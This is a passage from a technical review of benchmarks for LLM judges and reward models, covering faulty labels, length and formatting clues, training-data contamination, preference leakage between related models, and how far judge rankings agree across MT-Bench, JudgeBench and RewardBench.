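| −1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Suppose the weakest of these three models agrees with the label and the other two reject it. If the label is right, the probability of this pattern is 0.56 × 0.25 × 0.06, or about 0.008. If the label is wrong, the probability is 0.44 × 0.75 × 0.94, or about 0.31. The pattern is therefore about 37 times more likely if the label is wrong.

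Land and Bikel make the same comparison for every item using all their models, choosing the best values of a, b and c under each assumption. They flag the item if d = 0 fits better. They first estimate ability from items on which generally stronger models do better, so that wrong labels don't distort the estimates.

Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label is much simpler than item response theory and works nearly as well. Of the top 874 items, 79% were faulty, compared with 81% for item response theory. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also used patterns in models' answers to choose questions for experts to review. Benchmark makers who already have many models' answers can therefore look for bad labels with little extra work.

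### How many labels are faulty

The audit covered four judge benchmarks and three sets of factual multiple-choice questions. Land and Bikel dropped items on which every text-writing model gave the same answer or there was no clear favourite. They tested the remaining 19,164 items and flagged 874.

| Benchmark | Items tested | Flagged | Share | Section with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
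| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% | Chat, 13% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% | Precise instructions, 21% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% | Hard chat comparisons, 32% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% | Knowledge, 14% |
| Three factual tests | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% | GPQA Diamond, 4% |

GPT-5.4 then read strong models' arguments for and against the labels. It found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective (either response could reasonably win), compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

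There are so many unflagged items that the 3% amounts to about 550 faulty labels, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. Correcting only the flagged items would leave over 40% of the faulty labels in place.

All these figures depend on GPT-5.4, and models often disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, an older set of human preferences, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 191 label errors in the test set. At least two of three models confirmed 118 of these, and all three confirmed only 38.

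Land and Bikel also checked the most suspicious items, about 520, by hand. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real failures but sometimes accepted a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate. Their most convincing evidence comes from 27 items outside the main test whose labels every text-writing model had rejected. They inspected these by hand and judged 22 labels wrong and five subjective.

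The method can also flag items whose labels are correct. It flagged six of the 165 items in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers independent experts have confirmed. On such items, weak models guess while strong models choose the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same curve as a wrong label. Deleting flagged items without checking them could therefore remove the questions that expose mistakes shared by strong models.

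### Where faulty labels come from

Many faulty labels come from mechanical rules. To test for style bias, RM-Bench pairs short versions of right responses with elaborate versions of wrong ones. In one of its Hard comparisons, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response labelled right is too short to answer the request. It restates the task in a single sentence and contains no code, while the response labelled wrong contains a working program. Of the 27 labels that every text-writing model rejected, 15 come from the Hard chat comparisons.

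JudgeBench's rule that a response must end with its chosen letter written five times can also lead to inconsistent labels. In one maths item, both responses correctly reach 14, which is option E, but one ends with the number alone and the other with eight Es. Neither follows the instruction, yet JudgeBench labels the first right and the second wrong.

Other faults come from the datasets that a benchmark draws on. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The answer to the original textbook problem is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a question with ten options and marked 198.7 as correct, although 209.1 was also an option. JudgeBench copied this key and paired a response that gives 198.7 with one that gives 202.7, which is labelled wrong but is closer to the correct answer. A judge that solves the problem correctly will not find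 its answer in either response.

Some items have no single best answer. Another JudgeBench item asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is the square root of −80. One response calls this undefined, which is the usual convention for real numbers. The other gives the complex number 4i√5, which the label favours. Land and Bikel note that such items may still be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but are poor test items because each label is treated as correct.

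### The highest score worth reaching

Suppose a share w of a benchmark's pairs have the wrong label, and a share s have two equally good responses. A perfect judge will lose every pair of the first kind and win about half of the second, so its expected score is:

ceiling = 1 − w − s/2

If the audit's overall rates apply to JudgeBench, about 24 of the 241 pairs tested have a faulty label. A perfect judge would then score about 90% if all those labels are wrong, and about 95% if all those pairs are toss-ups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.4% and 95.6% in the comparison by Norman and colleagues. Either JudgeBench has fewer faults than the average rates imply, or the two judges agree with some labels that a perfect judge would have no reason to choose. In both cases, a one-point difference between them doesn't show which is the better judge.

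A reward model that often agrees with a benchmark's wrong labels may be over-fitted to that benchmark. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with wrong labels far more often than other reward models did, possibly for this reason.

Wrong labels also shrink the gaps between judges below the ceiling. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and one judge is right on 95% of all pairs and another on 85%. If the mislabelled pairs are no harder than the rest, the judges will score 86% and 78%, so a gap of 10 points becomes 8. But if the weaker judge only guesses on the mislabelled pairs and is still right on 85% of all pairs, it will agree with half of the wrong labels and score 85%, one point below the stronger judge's 86%.

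### Labels that surface form predicts

Methods that look for odd items are poorly suited to finding surface clues. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts spurious cues among the causes of bad items, and looks for items that fit poorly with the rest of the test. But if the same clue runs through a whole benchmark, the items fit together well, so this method can miss it. Trying to predict the labels from surface features alone is a more direct test.

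Chen and colleagues also trained three kinds of simple statistical model on part of a benchmark's labels and used them to predict the rest, in the same paper that tested whether judges notice overstated claims. None of the models uses the prompt. The first uses only the number of words in a response. The second uses ten measures, such as the numbers of line breaks, digits and hedging words. The third uses strings of three to five characters, which also carry a little of the content.

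| Benchmark | Pairs | Best prediction from surface form | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% | 0.249 |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% | 0.248 |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% | 0.095 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% | 0.348 |

Random guessing would score 50%. The paper's abstract reports a range of 55% to 67% for five sets, but only these four have paired results. The fifth, HelpSteer2, consists of ratings of single responses. The RewardBench 2 figure is also for separate pairs, while most of the actual test requires choosing among four responses.

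These percentages don't show how much of a judge's score comes from surface clues. The predictors learned the clues from the benchmark's own labels, which a judge normally doesn't have. Chen and colleagues could test a predictor on a set it wasn't trained on in only two cases, and kappa was 0.157 and 0.109. Most of the clues are therefore specific to one benchmark. The risk of relying on such clues is greatest for reward models trained on data made the same way as the test.

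*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in RewardBench's maths pairs, the right response puts its answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer". If this holds for all 447 maths pairs, a judge that looked only for the box and guessed on everything else would get 57.5% of RewardBench's pairs right. That 7.5-point gain over guessing is more than half of the surface predictor's lead.

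*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such clues. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, and statistical tests keep those that predict the label in two separate parts of the data. In RewardBench 2, the method found length and formatting clues in the Focus section and apologetic refusals in the safety section. It found none in the section on precise instructions, which has the benchmark's highest share of flagged labels. The labels there may often be wrong, but the errors may not follow surface patterns.

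### Why a limit on length reversed the clue

Better responses are often longer, so a judge can do well on many data sets by always picking the longer one. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's makers tried to prevent this by keeping the right response from being longer than the wrong one. But limiting length in only one direction makes the wrong response longer more often. In the published benchmark, the right response is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so always picking the shorter one is right in 59.7%.

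The limit can't have applied to the whole benchmark, since 40.3% of pairs break it, and other features may have added to the reversal. Safety pairs are a likely cause, because the right response is often a refusal and refusals tend to be short. Whatever the cause, a reward model biased towards short responses scores higher as a result. Removing the clue would have required the right response to be shorter about as often as it is longer, ideally within each section.

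### What crossing the styles achieves

RM-Bench is designed to have this balance. Across its nine comparisons per prompt, the right response is more elaborate in style as often as it is plainer, so preferring either style gives no overall advantage.

Because the benchmark includes more than one version of each response, it can also measure how much a judge relies on style. Wang and colleagues compared two of their own reward models, one trained on English preference data and one on multilingual data. When both responses were short, the models scored almost the same, at 84.6% and 84.7%. When the wrong response was the detailed version, the English model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual one only to 78.3%.

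RM-Bench's 54.7% in the surface audit is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the design works. The audit used 3,981 pairs, which is three per prompt instead of nine. If these are the three combinations with matching styles, the result is little evidence about the crossing. Also, when the predictors were given only one response at a time, their kappa on RM-Bench was 0.221, equivalent to about 61% accuracy. A predictor could rate both responses in a pair the same way and pick the higher-rated one, so it ought to do at least as well on pairs. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the predictors did worse.

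The crossing also produces some wrong labels, because the shortest versions of right responses are sometimes useless. In chat, 32% of the Hard comparisons are flagged, so a judge that prefers the longer response there may be right to do so. In maths, code and safety, the figure is about 5%, so a low Hard score is better evidence of style bias in those subjects than in chat. Benchmark makers who copy the design should check that every shortened response still answers the request.

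Some makers now test their own benchmarks for surface clues. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used a model to reword every response and found that reward models' preferences held, so the preferences probably don't depend on particular phrases. The test is weaker evidence that they don't depend on length, because a reworded response can easily be about as long as the original.

### A clue that people may really like

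Of the four benchmarks, MT-Bench has the most predictable labels, even though they are human votes. Chen and colleagues had expected human labels to be harder to predict from surface form than labels that follow from how the makers built each pair. They can't tell whether they were wrong in general or MT-Bench's voters prefer longer answers.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence that people really do like longer responses. It analysed ratings by 1,396 people of responses from 21 models, comparing only responses to the same prompt. Responses that were one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, which suggests that the ratings reflect what people want. But the study doesn't show that length itself caused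 the higher ratings, since longer responses may have contained more useful information. Half of the responses had 57 words or fewer, so a preference for more text is unsurprising.

Another possible explanation is that MT-Bench compares GPT-4 with much weaker models, so a predictor may partly be recognising which model wrote the answer. A real preference for length belongs in the labels if a benchmark is meant to measure what people like, but it would be a fault if the benchmark is meant to measure correctness.

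### Validation power

Chen and colleagues propose a measure of how much room a benchmark leaves for a judge to show more than sensitivity to surface form:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − the best surface predictor's agreement

Both terms are corrected for chance and must come from the same task, such as choosing between two responses. If validation power is close to zero, a high score is almost no evidence that a judge can assess quality, because a simple predictor can match people without doing so.

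The paper gives no human figures for the public benchmarks, but MT-Bench's own results allow a rough calculation. Without ties, two voters agreed 81% of the time. With chance at 50%, that gives a kappa of (0.81 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.62. The surface predictor's kappa was 0.35, so:

validation power ≈ 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27

In plain accuracy, people score 31 points above guessing and the surface predictor scores 17 above it, more than half as much. GPT-4's 85% agreement with voters is 18 points above the predictor, so its verdicts very probably reflect more than surface form. Agreement of 70% would have been almost no evidence of this. The calculation is approximate because the two figures may cover different selections of votes. It also treats agreement between two voters as the human limit. If a judge could reach 89%, the highest value consistent with that agreement, validation power would be 0.43.

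At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on a data set whose labels follow from how its makers produced each text. The surface predictor got 99.6% of the pairs right. Even if people agreed with every label, validation power would be below 0.01, and a judge with a near-perfect score might only be measuring length.

These values are upper limits, since a more capable predictor could find clues that the three simple ones missed. Validation power also doesn't measure whether the labels are right. If people make the same mistakes that appear in the labels, human agreement and validation power will be high, so a benchmark needs both kinds of audit.

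## Contamination of judges and of their tests

A judge can also do well on a benchmark because its training exposed it to the test or to something close to it. This is called contamination, and it can happen in four ways:

- The judge's training data contains the test prompts, but with other responses.
- The training data contains the test's response pairs together with their labels.
- The underlying model already knows the questions from which the makers built the benchmark.
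- The judge is related to the models that wrote or labelled the responses, and so shares their style or preferences without having seen the test.

Leaked labels should do the most damage, because a judge can then repeat a verdict from memory. An experiment on reasoning tests gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. No 2026 study appears to have run this experiment on a judge, and few studies from any year measure contamination in judges directly.

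A judge's prior exposure to source questions matters most on benchmarks with checkable answers, where the judge can solve the problem and pick the matching response. Under the formula given earlier for such a judge, with m at one half, a leak that raises the share of problems it can solve from 55% to 75% raises its judging accuracy from 66% to 81%. JudgeBench takes its exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU. According to *MMBench-Live* (2026), the makers of Llama 2 found that over 16% of MMLU's questions were contaminated. A judge that remembers an answer judges that pair correctly, but its score is a poor guide to how it will do on new questions.

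### The Skywork-Reward overlap

In the best-documented case, described in *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs, and the larger one took first place on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test.

Those prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a data set in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the user requests and the responses. The maintainers suspected that the prompts were in Llama's own training data and that Llama was reproducing them. RewardBench includes LLMBar, some of whose prompts come from Alpaca, a popular training set. The same prompts could therefore have entered the benchmark through LLMBar and the reward models' training data through Llama's output, without anyone copying the test.

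The maintainers' script searched for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words, and it found matches in other popular data sets too:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 of the 673 affected test prompts still had a match in the training data.

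They then retrained both models on the cleaned data. The smaller model's average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas both should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the scores. Removing every matching pair gave almost the same results.

This is fair evidence that the overlap did not raise the overall scores much, but it doesn't show that contamination is harmless, because only the prompts had leaked. Magpie Ultra's responses came from Llama and its labels from another reward model, ArmoRM, so the training pairs did not reveal RewardBench's verdicts. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs taught preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's, which would explain why removing them helped.

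Besides the cleaning, the retraining added a small validation set to decide when to stop, which alone could have improved the models. The average also hides some changes in individual sections. On the hard chat section, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, the larger model lost 1.5 points and the smaller one gained 1.1. With roughly 450 pairs in that section, these changes amount to about seven and five verdicts, too few to show an effect in either direction. A more informative test would compare the change in accuracy on the 673 affected prompts with the change on all the others.

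A leak in one data set can affect much of a leaderboard. In a follow-up paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

### What overlap search can find

An overlap search lists every sequence of n consecutive words (an n-gram) in each test prompt and looks for them in the training data. The question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level, and why is it lower on a high mountain?" has 18 words, so it contains twelve sequences of seven words and six of thirteen. The search flags any training prompt that shares at least one of these sequences.

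When n is small, the search finds more copies but also flags stock phrases that appear in thousands of unrelated prompts. Increasing n reduces these false alarms, but the search then misses short prompts. "Name a color of the rainbow" has six words, so a search for sequences of seven or more words will miss even an exact copy unless it treats short prompts separately.

For their second generation of reward models, Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. They then searched for sequences of 5 to 13 words, this time in the responses as well as the prompts, and had a large Qwen model sort the matches. It classified none of them as real contamination. Including the responses is a clear improvement, because a matching prompt doesn't show whether the response leaked too.

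All of these searches miss reworded questions. "Give the boiling point of water at sea level and explain why it drops with altitude" means the same as the example above, but the longest sequence they share is four words, and a translation normally shares none. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists paraphrases, near-duplicates and data sets derived from a benchmark among the leaks that exact matching misses.

Some developers therefore also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a small language model, combined this with n-gram matching, removed the suspect items from its tests and compared the scores before and after. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The tests were general, but the same comparison would work for judges and doesn't require retraining. However, the score could shift even without a leak if the removed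 items are easier or harder than the rest.

Both methods need access to the training data. Developers of commercial models rarely publish it, so outsiders can't run either search on the models most people use as judges.

### Agreement with wrong labels

Wrong labels can help detect contamination despite this obstacle, since a judge that agrees with them may have learned them. In the audit by Land and Bikel, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B stood out by agreeing with 78% of the flagged labels on the judge benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. No reward model stood out in this way on factual multiple-choice tests.

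Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's training data came from public preference sets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Alternatively, even without leaked text, its developers may have fitted it to the benchmarks indirectly, through their choice of synthetic data and of which version to keep. Liu and colleagues did track an early version's average score on six public benchmarks during training, though they also had their own validation set.

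For memorization alone to explain the gap, the model would need to have memorized about 65% of the flagged labels and to agree with the rest as often as its peers do (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.38 ≈ 0.78). That share is high given that the makers searched for overlap, although their searches could have missed reworded copies.

A model trained to ignore style may also accept many of RM-Bench's flagged labels without being contaminated, because they favour a short response over an elaborate one. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B scored 86.5% on the Hard comparisons, while the best earlier reward model in its developers' table scored 62.8%. But these comparisons account for only 262 of the 842 flagged labels. Even if the model accepted all 262 and its peers accepted none, that would explain only 31 of the 40 points.

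Land and Bikel call the result a screening signal, not proof. They could not check it because the developers had not released the training data. Their result is still the closest thing from 2026 to a direct measurement of judge contamination.

### Preference leakage

Kinship between models can bias a judge even when nothing from the test has leaked. A developer often trains a new model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger model, and then uses a strong model to judge the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the writer of the training answers and the judge are related. (They are not the team behind the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*.) They distinguish three kinds of kinship:

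- The writer and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's output.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions of both models without instruction training, because that training could already have included other models' answers. The copies then competed in pairs on two sets of chatbot questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805). The judges for each pair were the two models whose answers the copies had been trained on.

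#### The leakage score

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student taught by model i. The score compares each judge's verdict on its own student with the average of the two judges' verdicts:

A(i) = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

A(j) = (W(j, j) + W(j, i)) / 2

leakage score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

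When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to d / (4A(1 − A)), where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and A is their average. For evenly matched students, the score is about equal to the gap, here 18.3 points. The same gap gives a higher score when one student is much better, such as 28.6% when A is 0.2.

#### Results by judge and benchmark

These are the leakage scores, in per cent, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

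| Judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini and Claude | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

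Leakage is clear in four of the six pairs of judges, including all three that include Gemini. The score can't show which judge in a pair is biased, because it only measures how far the two disagree in favour of their own students. Three annotators therefore compared responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least, measured against the annotators' majority votes. A score near zero is also ambiguous, since GPT-4o and Llama may both be fair or may prefer the same style.

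Scores were mostly higher on Arena-Hard, possibly because its questions are harder or cover different subjects. Rewording the judging prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, so differences of a few points between cells mean little.

#### Results by kinship

Li and colleagues varied the kinship using Mistral students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families:

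| Relation between writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model was first trained on the judge's answers and then wrote the training answers for a new student model. The bias was almost as strong after this extra step. A model trained on data from a small open model may therefore pick up the preferences of whichever large model the small one was trained on.

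The low scores in the last row may be partly due to weaker judges, as well as weaker kinship. The judges there were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and less capable. Noisier verdicts bring win rates closer to 50%, which also shrinks the leakage score.

Leakage rose steadily with the share of the related model's answers in the student's training data, with no safe threshold. When students learned from the related model's choices between two responses instead, the average score was only 5.2%. This suggests that training on a model's answers transfers its preferences much more than training on its choices does.

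#### Style as the carrier

When asked to recognise their own students' answers, judges mostly scored near or below chance. A small trained classifier, however, identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing does carry traces of their teachers. When a Qwen model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini judges, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Style therefore explains part of the leakage, which was also weakest on maths questions, where style should matter least.

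The evidence from public leaderboards is much weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT output higher than LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) did with human votes, by an average of 1.33 places. A difference of about one place across three models is too little to support a conclusion.

#### Later evidence

A direct replication with current models does not seem to exist, but related work is consistent with the original result. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies the reverse case, in which the judge is the student. Judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts preferred GPT-4's responses to an unrelated model's far more often than the quality of the responses justified. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for family preference in panels whose members never grade their own text. It cites earlier findings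 that judges favour their own model family even when they grade against a rubric, and that they favour models that behave like them.

A judge's bias toward text from a related model does little harm when that model wrote both responses in a pair, as on JudgeBench, because the bias largely cancels out. It does not cancel out when the related model wrote the labels, as on RMB.

### Self-preference without the illusion

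Self-preference is narrower than preference leakage, because it concerns only text that the judge wrote. A developer can avoid it by never using a judge to grade its own answers, but this doesn't prevent leakage, where the text comes from another model whose training data may be secret.

To separate self-preference from real differences in quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted judgement of the same answers:

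self-preference = judge's score for its own answers − trusted score for those answers

This removes the advantage of a judge that really writes better. But if the scores are absolute marks, a judge that is generous to everyone will also seem to prefer itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids that problem by using ranks. In that medical study, the bias persisted after controlling for generosity and position, and for seven of eight judges it persisted without the ranking rubric.

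Hard questions cause a more serious problem for measurements of self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably doesn't know the right answer, so it may accept anyone's wrong answer. Suppose it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one in 40% of cases, but also prefers another model's equally wrong answer in 36%. Only four of those 40 percentage points then reflect self-preference. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied this kind of baseline to reproductions of four well-known studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

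This doesn't refute the medical study, which measured something different. In that study, outside judges ranked the same answers, so a bad answer that fooled every judge would not count as bias. But a judge with a mistaken medical belief would write it into its answer and then rank that answer highly. The ranks don't show whether a judge favors its answer because of a mistaken belief or because it wrote the answer, and both are equally harmful to a developer who needs correct verdicts.

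The objection applies less to the leakage experiment, because both judges compare the same two students. Uncertainty would make a judge's verdicts noisier but would not by itself make each judge prefer its own student.

### Defences and what they cost

#### New prompts and newer tests

Building a benchmark from unseen human prompts closes the first two routes, at least on the day of release. Of the nine test sets that Malik and colleagues compare, only RewardBench 2 and the human-vote part of another benchmark, PPE, use such prompts. Collecting them is slow work. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 good prompts, mostly from users who had agreed to share their chats, and dropped more than a third after manual checks. They checked the prompts for overlap with tests of chat models but not with judges' training data, so they can't rule out that a particular judge has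 seen them.

An easier option is to draw items from the validation sets of existing datasets, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does. Developers usually leave these sets out of training, but they don't have to.

Developers can also choose tests by date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. This requires no new annotation, but it leaves few benchmarks to choose from, and the list shrinks with each new base model. It also protects only against contamination from the base model's training data, so developers still have to check any preference data they add later.

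#### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping a test private protects it for longer, but someone then has to run every judge on the owners' behalf, and outsiders can't check the labels for errors. Testing a commercial judge also means sending its provider every prompt and response, so only the labels stay secret. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that even unpublished problems may enter training data over time. The measures it lists include encryption and canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that let developers find a benchmark's items and filter them out. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they work only if developers cooperate, and a paraphrased copy probably won't contain the string.

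Regularly refreshing the test, as MMBench-Live does for models that handle images, limits the damage from any one leak. But the makers have to pay for new labels each time, and they can compare scores across editions only if they rerun the older judges on the new test.

Benchmarks are easier to refresh when a model generates the items, especially items with planted flaws. But the model may reproduce prompts it has memorised, as Llama probably did when generating prompts for Magpie Ultra. Generating items also reintroduces the advantage that judges can have on tests made by themselves or related models, as GPT-5.5 had on the RankJudge test it generated.

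#### Unrelated writers and labellers

The most direct defence against kinship is to take responses and labels from models unrelated to the judges. If the judges under test include all the strongest models, the benchmark's makers must use weaker models or pay people instead. RewardBench 2 takes responses from many writer models, which reduces the advantage of any one family. RankJudge builds its test twice with different writers, which roughly doubles the cost of generation but shows how much each judge's rank depends on the writer. Neither approach helps against undisclosed inheritance.

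Developers can also correct the verdicts afterwards. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled pairs, measuring how much more often GPT-4's errors favoured the related model than the other one. The bias was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 when they instructed the judge to be impartial. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 15.6. Estimating the bias on similar examples and subtracting it lowered it most, to 7.3, but a developer needs a separate set of examples for each kind of task. The paper's appendix describes the pairs as GPT-4 against its own student models, so this test may have measured self-preference more than leakage.

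## Whether benchmarks agree with one another and with practical use

Even a benchmark with correct labels and no contamination helps a developer only if its scores predict how well judges do on other material. Researchers have tested this by running the same judges on several benchmarks and by checking whether high-scoring judges do well when used to choose responses, train models and rank systems.

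### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa | Average error rate | Average gap between accuracy and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.376 | 0.511 | 17.0% | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.271 | 0.875 | 20.9% | 23.7 points |
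| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.616 | 0.898 | 8.8% | 10.2 points |

The judges' kappas span 13.5 points on MT-Bench, 28.2 on RewardBench and 60.4 on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 judges also moved at least four places in the ranking between two of the benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. According to the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three throughout, but Claude is fourth on RewardBench in the paper's own ranking.

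Most of the disagreement is between MT-Bench and the other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Based on the published ranks, the rank correlation is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and either of them. One likely reason is that MT-Bench's labels record which response people preferred, while the other two mostly record which response is right.

MT-Bench also hardly separates the judges. The 13 judges ranked fifth to 17th are within 3.5 points of kappa of each other. Llama and MiniMax, at opposite ends of that group, are 43 points apart on JudgeBench. With 2,391 votes, each MT-Bench kappa has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and probably more because the votes cover only 80 questions. Many of the middle rankings are therefore partly due to chance.

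Norman and colleagues say that JudgeBench discriminates between judges 4.5 times more sharply than MT-Bench. That figure compares the spreads but does not account for the number of pairs. A typical kappa has a standard error of about four points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and one point on RewardBench's 2,981, so the spread is about 14 standard errors on JudgeBench and 28 on RewardBench. RewardBench still separates weak judges from strong ones well, but its top eight judges are within 2.7 points of each other.

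The ranking might also change if the judges could reason at length. To keep the judges comparable, the researchers switched off built-in reasoning for most of the models that have it and capped it at 128 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They list no such setting for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-OSS-120B, which may partly explain why both ranked much higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

### What 85% agreement on MT-Bench means

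Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but chance alone can't explain it. If labels and verdicts split evenly between two classes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70, and with three equally common classes it gives 0.775.

The more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. The accuracy figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. The paper's appendix lists MT-Bench's possible labels as A, B and tie, so kappa probably includes the ties, although the paper doesn't say so. Suppose people call a tie on a quarter of the pairs and otherwise prefer each response equally often. A judge that never calls a tie, and is right on 85% of the other pairs, then gets:

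agreement = 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375

chance agreement = 2 × 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.375

kappa = (0.6375 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.42

If the judge also recognised one human tie in eight, its kappa would be 0.47, very close to the published value.

Results on the other two benchmarks support this explanation. When two classes are equally common, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the gap between accuracy and kappa equals the error rate. The average gap is within three points of the average error rate on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but more than twice the error rate on MT-Bench.

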